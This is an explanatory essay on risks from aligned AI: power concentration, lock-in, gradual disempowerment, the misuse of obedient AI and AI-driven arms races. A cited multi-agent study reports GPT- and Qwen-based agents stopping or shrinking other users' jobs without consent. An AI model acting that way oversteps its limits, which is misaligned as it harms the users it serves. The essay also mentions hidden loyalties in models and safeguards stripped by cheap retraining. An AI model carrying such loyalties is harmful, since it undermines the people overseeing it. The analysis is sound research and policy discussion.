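More than half of that risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its rulers would not need a coup at home, because a few people already govern the country without effective checks. They would need to get ahead of everyone else, and computing hardware is a serious obstacle. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's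 most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. China, the most likely autocracy to try, would have to overcome that disadvantage, perhaps with its industrial base. It would then have to turn a lead in AI into control over countries with nuclear weapons, which would be very hard unless the lead were enormous.

The other main route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. A president commands the armed forces and can keep regulators away, while the company can supply the AI and decide whom it obeys. Courts, legislators, military officers and the company's own staff might all resist, and the plan would work only if some of them failed. AI might by then have replaced many of the officers and staff, making their resistance easier to overcome.

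Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, this figure is lower mainly because a government can watch a company on its own territory grow and step in before the company is too strong to restrain.

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with an ownership structure that gives outside shareholders almost no control, which bears on these estimates. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that a trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. They can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, which lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members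 for 90 days.

So a handful of people can lawfully control one of the world's leading AI developers, and its other investors can't outvote them. This is some evidence that a few people could control powerful AI. It is not evidence that the founders want political power, or that they could secretly change whom the company's models obey. The structure also divides authority between the founders and the trust, and it may protect the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so it is uncertain how long this division will last.

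Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the other half of the problem, the state's power over the company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation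 under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute supports nonplus's view that a government has strong means to restrain an AI company. But a head of government could use the same means to force an unwilling company into an alliance, so they make it harder for a company to take power alone and easier for a head of government to take it with a company's help. The court's reasoning is close to the worry about hidden loyalties, since an army that depends on a private firm's AI has to trust the firm. None of this shows that officials planned to use Claude against the public, and a government can have legitimate reasons for refusing to let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. The company also resisted the state publicly and judges ruled both ways, which is roughly what one would expect if checks and balances still work.

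nonplus describes the 23% as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Models of this kind are very sensitive to their inputs. Suppose a route requires four steps. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has about a 6% chance overall. If each has a 70% chance, the total is about 24%. Few people could confidently say whether a step such as "the courts fail to stop it" deserves 50% or 70%. The 23% is useful for showing where one careful person thinks the danger lies, but no data would contradict an estimate of 5% or 50%.

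It is also easy to overlook that the 23% estimate assumes superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by then, and alignment a 60% chance of being solved if it does, should put the overall chance at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11%. But the 23% is the relevant figure for judging aligned AI. If rule by a tiny group were the only way to reach the terrible future, and that future had the invented 10% chance, about 43% of such groups would have to turn out terribly. Whether they would is a separate question, which depends on the character and incentives of the people in charge.

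### How control could become permanent

Past dictatorships ended because the ruler died, the people or the army rebelled, another country invaded, or later generations came to believe in something else. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can, could remove these sources of instability. The result would be lock-in, a situation that is nearly impossible to reverse.

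"AGI and Lock-in" argues that it would be technologically feasible for AGI to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and for institutions made of AGI to competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. People have long been able to preserve texts, but the people who interpret them change. American judges still disagree about what the Constitution meant to its framers.

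Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an AGI could take over the job of interpreting a regime's constitution. The regime's founders would train an AGI to understand the constitution, give it the power to enforce the document, and store copies of the AGI in several places. Because the AGIs that did the daily work would learn and change, the regime would periodically reload the original AGI to check that they still pursued their initial goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their answers as final.

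Digital storage makes copying fairly easy. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance per year of an error at a given point, that errors in different copies are independent, and that the regime repairs every copy each year to match the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong at that point in a given year is about 0.03% with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. A more serious danger is a mistake in the original, which every copy would share.

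Succession crises could disappear too. Forethought calls death a natural brake on the persistence of any particular set of values or power structure. If medicine kept a dictator alive indefinitely, he would never need an heir, and if he did die, he could leave AI in charge with instructions to continue his policies.

80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings "won't have any bite" if AI does all the economic and military work. The regime might also stop a rebellion before it started. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, recalls the screens in George Orwell's *1984*, through which the state's employees watch for dissent. Even East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, which had around 90,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, couldn't follow everyone all the time. AI could read every message and listen to every conversation, and its operators would not need to recruit watchers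 who might sympathise with the people they watched.

The remaining check is foreign powers. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and stopped because Vietnam invaded. If a regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign power to invade it. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader in AI might be the first to claim resources in space and could then become impossible to catch, though it notes that nobody knows whether moving first in space gives such an advantage.

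*AGI and lock-in* argues that AGI would make extreme lock-in possible, or "technologically feasible" in the words of its summary. The people in charge would also have to want it. An AI that obeys a living ruler will change its policies whenever he changes his mind, so to make his values permanent he would have to bind himself as well as everyone else. If 20 people share power, they have to agree on one set of instructions, and each may prefer to keep some AI of their own in case the others cheat. But a regime can last a very long time without fixed values, and even if the ruler's opinions drifted for a million years, nobody else would have any say in them.

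### What might keep power divided

Rivals are the most obvious check. While several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, the others can resist if one attempts a takeover. How long they stay evenly matched depends mostly on whether automated research greatly speeds up AI progress or soon runs into limits. Competition among countries also doesn't protect people from their own rulers. If five stable dictatorships divided the world, there would be no single ruler, but most of humanity would still be powerless.

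Law is another check, and it has many supporters. 80,000 Hours points out that extreme power concentration is against the interests of nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, who would lose out to whoever won. Voters, journalists and politicians are likely to resist if they can tell what is happening. Its profile suggests requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do, auditing models for hidden loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, and writing contracts between companies and governments so that neither gains too much influence. The LessWrong post proposes requiring several parties to authorise consequential actions, and giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another.

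These rules do little unless someone enforces them. A court that rules against a president depends on armed people to respect the ruling. If AI replaces them, the ruling has force only if the AI obeys the law rather than the president, and someone has to build it that way before the crisis, for example by training it to refuse to help with power grabs. Rules can also shift the risk from one group to another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official.

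Would-be dictators have a good reason not to stage a coup with an AI they suspect is misaligned, since it might turn on them afterwards. Successful alignment would remove this check if it let them trust the AI completely.

The last possibility is to give everyone powerful AI. Page expects this to help citizens hold politicians to account, because an AI agent could easily check a minister's statements against the evidence and against what the minister said last year. That would help against the route in which elections stop mattering, provided the agents are not biased. It would help less against a coup, because being well informed would not enable citizens to stop drones.

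In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) considers the more ambitious idea that people could use personal AI to protect their own interests. Dickens argues that liberty has survived partly because power is fairly evenly spread, so the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. After artificial superintelligence (ASI), Dickens argues, people would have civil liberties only if those controlling it allowed them. Putting a democratic government in charge of AI would not solve this, because the government would then be the controller. Dickens thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced, but doesn't expect this to happen automatically and would rather pause frontier development altogether.

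People with equal access to a model can also have unequal power. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, but running millions of copies takes data centres that few people own. A citizen with one AI lawyer would be badly outmatched by a government with ten million of them. Spreading the computing power as well would narrow that gap, but it would also give more people the means to do serious harm. Dickens accepts that the spread of AI raises the risk of catastrophe from competition, and 80,000 Hours concedes that terrorists would find it much harder to make AI-designed bioweapons if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

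## Could people lose control although every AI does as it is told?

Spreading powerful AI widely would make it harder for a small group to seize power, but people could still lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of this idea. It argues that large institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so an institution that treats people badly enough weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than voting does, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy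 or state that could manage without them.

### What institutions need from people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Companies grow coffee and build houses because people want them and can pay, and most people can pay because they work. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and, without some other income, their influence over what companies produce. Workers would also permanently lose the power to strike, which depends on employers being unable to replace them.

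If AI replaces human work rather than amplifying it, workers who lose one task may have no other to move to. Economists often reply that people could still find some work at some wage, because even a very productive AI economy would gain by leaving certain jobs to them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, accepts this in principle but answers that employing people has costs besides their wages. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and adults might one day seem just as slow and unreliable next to AI.

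Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely while harming people, because it would no longer need them to survive. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training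 data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

The state's dependence on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has restrained rulers. Kulveit and colleagues think it also helps explain why countries built schools and extended political rights. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and points out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

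The people in charge of these institutions will also be under pressure to use more AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country with a slower army may lose a war. People who resist using more AI therefore tend to lose their positions to people who accept it.

Influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as good, so a healthy state may fail to correct a bad economy, and public opinion may fail to correct the state. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

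### From taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits

An example with invented numbers shows how the losses could build on one another. Suppose a government spends £10 billion on schools, which raises the pupils' lifetime earnings by £30 billion. If it collects 40% of those extra earnings in tax, it gets back £12 billion, so it would gain by educating children even if it cared nothing for them. Suppose instead that AI does most of the work, and the same schooling raises earnings by only £3 billion. The government then gets back £1.2 billion and loses £8.8 billion. It could raise more by spending the money on power stations for AI companies and taxing their profits.

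The schools might stay open for years, because voters and many politicians like them. But the treasury would no longer have a financial reason to defend them.

People who have lost their wages might reasonably vote for the state to share out the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state, rather than the economy, to protect their interests. The government would pay its citizens' living costs instead of depending on their taxes, so it would have leverage over them and lose little revenue in a tax revolt. Voters could still remove it, but the companies that provide most of its revenue could spend heavily on lobbying, and their AI might supply much of what voters read. Automated police could stop protests early. As people lost each of these ways to influence the state, they would find it harder to keep the others.

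Duvenaud expects politics to become more desperate as well. If the only way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay your group more, many people will become full-time activists. Governments would then have a new reason to limit citizens' influence.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares this situation to that of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. These states are worse at improving ordinary people's living standards than countries with more varied economies. Drago argues that governments and companies with AI that replaces labour will have similar incentives, with much more at stake. They will get little back from educating or employing people, so they will stop investing in them.

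The comparison is good evidence that the incentive is real, but not that states always act on it. Norway became rich from oil and remained a generous democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Today's democracies have that advantage too. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the effect may be worse in a state that needs neither. Oil also keeps its value in the ground, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, which might leave less to share with everyone else.

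### Why obedient AI doesn't prevent it

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to leave military decisions to human officers or hand them to faster AI. If both keep the officers, each gets a result worth 3. If both switch to AI, neither gains an advantage and both have less control, so each gets 2. If only one switches, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country does better by switching whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3.

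An honest and perfectly aligned AI adviser could explain all this to each government. But unless the two governments could make and enforce an agreement, the adviser would still have to recommend handing over control. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off. Making each AI more obedient does not solve it, because each AI already does what its owner wants.

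Duvenaud's everyday example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it, and many of its creators would rather make something better but would lose their audience if they did. Giving them all an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards.

It can also be unclear whose orders an institution's AI should follow. In comments on a critique of the paper, Kulveit considers AI that works for the American government. If the AI is loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes something like a dictatorship. If it is loyal to the state as an institution, people may approve whatever the AI proposes, with nobody really in charge.

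*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace people from paid work until they cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection against this has to come after AI is in use. Governments would have to manage how AI enters society and make sure people's needs are met.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if people solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. The argument so far does not justify that much confidence. It shows that aligned AI could still lead to a bad outcome, but how likely that is depends on how strong the competition is and whether people can make agreements.

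*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because if millions of people in a country were losing their livelihoods, there might be strikes, riots or a change of government long before AI could run everything, and any of these could interrupt the progress.

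### One agent each

Researchers have begun to test a small version of the problem, in which each person has an AI agent and all the agents draw on the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single "coordinator" agent that served every user. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers wanted their changes added to software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full. In the fourth, groups of friends or travellers had to agree on a shared order or booking.

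The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Software deadline | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
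| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Shared orders and bookings | One user's particular request honoured | About half as often as the coordinator | About twice as often as the teams |

When the agents sharing the computing budget could not communicate, their score fell to 7%. Larger teams also tended to stall. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in a team of four ever acted, but only 10% did in a team of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those based on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a better total sometimes left particular users worse off.

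Many of the failures were mundane. In the shared orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it only 47–67% of the time. When the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, Opus 5 succeeded on 73% of the runs it had failed, compared with about 46% when it repeated them without this block. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

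Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no conflict of interest. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average. When the researchers gave every agent in a group the same number, the average fell to 5.12, but when each agent got a different number, it rose to 7.25. Overall, the agents chose each option about equally often in both cases. The different numbers seem to have helped by stopping agents in the same group from all making the same choice. One of the other models, Haiku, did not benefit from the different numbers.

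These experiments show that a group can get a poor result even when each agent is working for its own user, but they are fairly weak evidence about whether a society would lose control. The simulated users had no courts, prices or elections, and their agents had no long history of dealing with one another. Nobody in the simulations gradually lost influence. Many of the mistakes came from agents that were inactive or hadn't read a message, whereas gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen even with very capable AI.

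In the computing setting, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a leader told to maximise the total value. Societies have always used rules and leaders for this purpose. But the researchers could impose a leader, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can assume one exists where people's agents happen to meet. A single coordinator for a whole society would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

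### Would people keep control anyway?

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that whoever owns the AI will receive its profits. The owners can have AI invest the money for them without the AI owning anything itself. Even if AIs did earn wages, competition between AIs that anyone can copy might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

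On this view, most people could lose their influence, but the owners and political leaders would keep theirs. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control. It is much less comforting to people who own no shares, because rule by a few owners might be nearly as bad for them as everyone losing control.

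Kulveit answers that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides what it collects or how to spend the money. Duvenaud gives the similar example of English aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Monarchs kept their titles and palaces but lost nearly all their power. The human owners of an AI economy might likewise keep their legal rights while understanding and deciding less and less.

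A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thinks this history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual drift, since economic change caused much of their decline. They show that owners can lose influence without anyone confiscating their property. But they lost their position to other people, and most of the population was better off as a result.

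The disagreement is partly about what staying in control requires. If people have to approve every important decision, they will slow their AI down and lose to rivals who don't require approval. But people could also tell their AI to compete as hard as it can, and decide only what to do with the proceeds. That would slow the AI very little. It works if the AI stays loyal over a long period and its owners can still tell whether it is doing what they want.

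Good advice should help with the second condition. Davidson points out that the leaders of a few countries and companies could ask a truthful superintelligence whether they were about to lose their power, and would have strong reason to listen. Duvenaud calls honest AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but doubts it will be enough, because people can often see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with some wars. Perfect advice was not enough for the two countries in the example.

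Davidson replies that a few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can cooperate. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose the two countries face the same choice repeatedly, and each threatens to hand over forever if the other does so once. A country that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if the chance of another round is always 50% or more. But if handing over first could win the whole contest, there might never be another round, and the threat would not deter anyone. One of the paper's authors adds in the discussion that cooperation requires the parties to agree on how to divide the gains, and that there may be no obviously fair division.

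Ordinary people may not get honest advice. Duvenaud suspects that governments will not let citizens have AI that is good at organising opposition to them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry more about companies. They expect that if the firms that dominate search, communication and commerce also control people's agents, surveillance will increase and those firms will become even more dominant. They propose agents that users control, which would need public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own.

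Customers might also prefer flattery. To make the best case for the paper, Davidson imagines companies that could make truthful AI but don't, because it would make them look bad and people like being told they are right. Eventually even the companies' own staff have no honest AI to consult. He found this more convincing than he expected but still thinks it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and employees would want a truthful version for themselves.

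A gradual loss of control would give people more time to respond than a coup, which might be over within days. Voters could change the law and shareholders could replace a board. But people would be losing the influence they need to do this, so they would have to act while governments still needed their work and their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions it makes, so that people notice in time if they are losing control. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of control.

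Davidson proposes that the state provide people with an income by using taxes on AI to give everyone capital. The law would require them to invest it and spend only the returns. If a fund of £500,000 earned 5% a year, its owner would have £25,000 a year without needing a new vote on benefits. Duvenaud's worry would still apply, because a person who can't work has only her property and the state's willingness to protect it, and she can't earn back any savings she loses.

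### When is losing control a net harm?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle even to meet their basic needs. The first could look like a golden age. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of its income fell from 100% to 5%, their total income would still be five times what it was before.

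Prosperity of this kind might not last. If the amount of land is fixed and its price rises a hundredfold with the economy, someone whose income rises fivefold can buy only a twentieth as much land as before. People who already owned their homes could stay in them, unless property taxes rose with the land's value. Duvenaud notes that people already defend such taxes as a way to push older owners out of houses larger than they need. He imagines a government that comes to regard a family's acre as a decadent waste, because the same acre could power millions of digital minds. Leaving people enough to live on would take a tiny share of what such an economy produced, especially once it expanded into space, but somebody would have to be willing and able to protect that share.

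If nobody did, and people ended up poorer than they would have been without advanced AI, the outcome would have harmed them overall on almost any view. If they stayed rich and safe, someone who cares only about the wellbeing of people now alive should probably count the outcome as a benefit, but someone who cares about the whole future would also have to consider what the AI economy does with the rest of the resources. If it grows only for the sake of growing, the loss could be vast even though nobody alive has suffered, and people might not organise against it because they would have little to complain about.

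Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better. Duvenaud partly agrees. He expects that in a good future AI will make most decisions, provided people would approve of them if asked. A retired woman who hands her money to a good trustee has similarly given up control, and may be better off for it. But she can dismiss the trustee if he starts to ignore her. People who had lost their economic and political power might not find out that their AI economy had stopped serving them until they could no longer change it.

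## Could the transition to advanced AI cause a disaster?

Gradual disempowerment could take decades, but aligned AI might do its worst damage in the first few years, while people are still adapting to it. It could help someone make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, frighten one great power into attacking another, or change society faster than governments can respond.

### Discoveries that nobody can take back

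In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than good policy.

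Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people abandon the cities and the police may execute anyone they catch with the banned materials.

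Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

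AI could make a disaster more likely by giving more people the skill to cause one. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If 1,000 people know how to make it, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would release it. If AI gives a million people the same ability, the chance is over 99.99%, even though nobody's motives have changed.

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that AI capable of making great discoveries can hardly avoid giving this sort of help, because a deep understanding of reality is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have made the benefits possible without also making the weapons possible. Similarly, an AI that understands viruses well enough to defeat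 them will know a lot about how to make them more dangerous.

Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An AI that designed the virus would be perfectly aligned with the cultist. A commercial model with good safeguards would refuse, but armies, open-source developers and people who value truth above all will want AI with fewer limits, and the limits are easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

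Such people are rare, but they exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, partly because it was not very good at carrying them out. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

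Nielsen himself thinks the best reply is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen DNA orders and infiltrate cults, and they will have AI to help them. People have coped with thousands of inventions by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this to keep working for a while, but doubts that institutions could keep up with an AI that discovered dangerous technologies much faster. Defence can also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for free, but the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires.

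After Matrice Jacobine (2025) shared *ASI existential risk* on a discussion forum, a reader named Sharmake objected that only biotechnology, and perhaps nanotechnology, could plausibly be both cheap and easy enough to make and capable of ending humanity. Sharmake also expected people with an aligned superintelligence to build huge arrays of solar collectors in space within a century, spreading civilisation out so much that people could easily stop a disaster in one place from reaching the others. This is a decent reason for optimism about the distant future, but it leaves up to a century in which nearly everyone lives on one planet. Nielsen's main example also involves biotechnology, which Sharmake treats as an exception.

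The other reader, Chris Leong, replied that the defences Nielsen prefers are imperfect and so only buy time. An aligned superintelligence might be far more reliable than any human institution, and could provide a stable solution. But to do so, it would have to find and stop everyone misusing other AIs. Whoever it obeyed could then use it to stop everyone else from doing anything, which again raises the danger of power concentration.

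### Attacks with AI that obeys the attacker

Computer crime offers the best evidence so far, because criminals already use obedient AI on a large scale. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers took software that security teams normally use to run test attacks on their own systems and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Their attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent.

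The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that the agency believed good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

This is good evidence that making AI obedient doesn't prevent misuse, and that criminals adopt new tools within months. But it is poor evidence that AI has produced a black ball, since organisations can still protect themselves by following ordinary advice, though many don't. Earlier in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find in enormous numbers, according to Martin (2026),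 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne added that AI was helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, which runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

Defenders may win this contest in the end. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that software companies neglect security partly because programmers are expensive and new features sell better. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies can have both security and new features, and a small hospital can afford a security team that works around the clock. Attackers may still do better at first if they adopt AI sooner. The essay expresses less confidence about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, but a vaccine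 takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

### Why a rival might attack first

A country could start a war over AI because it expects its rival's AI to work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would do nothing while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might quickly invent weapons that gave it an overwhelming advantage, and might even make its enemies' nuclear weapons useless. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use AI peacefully. An intelligence explosion might also make a small lead decisive.

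Fear of being subjugated could lead a government to attack a rival's AI programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government values its present security at 100 and subjugation at 0, and expects an outcome worth 50 if it attacks now. If it waits and has a probability *p* of being subjugated, its expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*), so attacking looks better once *p* is above 50%. The rival can do the same calculation and may decide to attack first.

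Bostrom calls this kind of vulnerability "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If tracking submarines had been easy, whichever side fired first might have survived mostly unharmed, and each would have had to worry that the other was about to fire. AI that could find the submarines, or shoot down the missiles, might create that situation.

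Alignment would not remove the motive. Hendrycks and Khoja think other countries have reason to fear both that a state will lose control of its superintelligence and that the state will keep control. Solving alignment deals with the first fear but leaves the second, and may strengthen it, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is more useful as a weapon against other countries.

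Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to manage the danger through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, to try to deter others from making one. A state might begin by secretly interfering with a model's training and go as far as attacking data centres.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that MAIM would work. Mazarr, of the policy research institute RAND, sets out their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. There is also no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Each side would therefore study the other's research with near paranoia, and could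 easily start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

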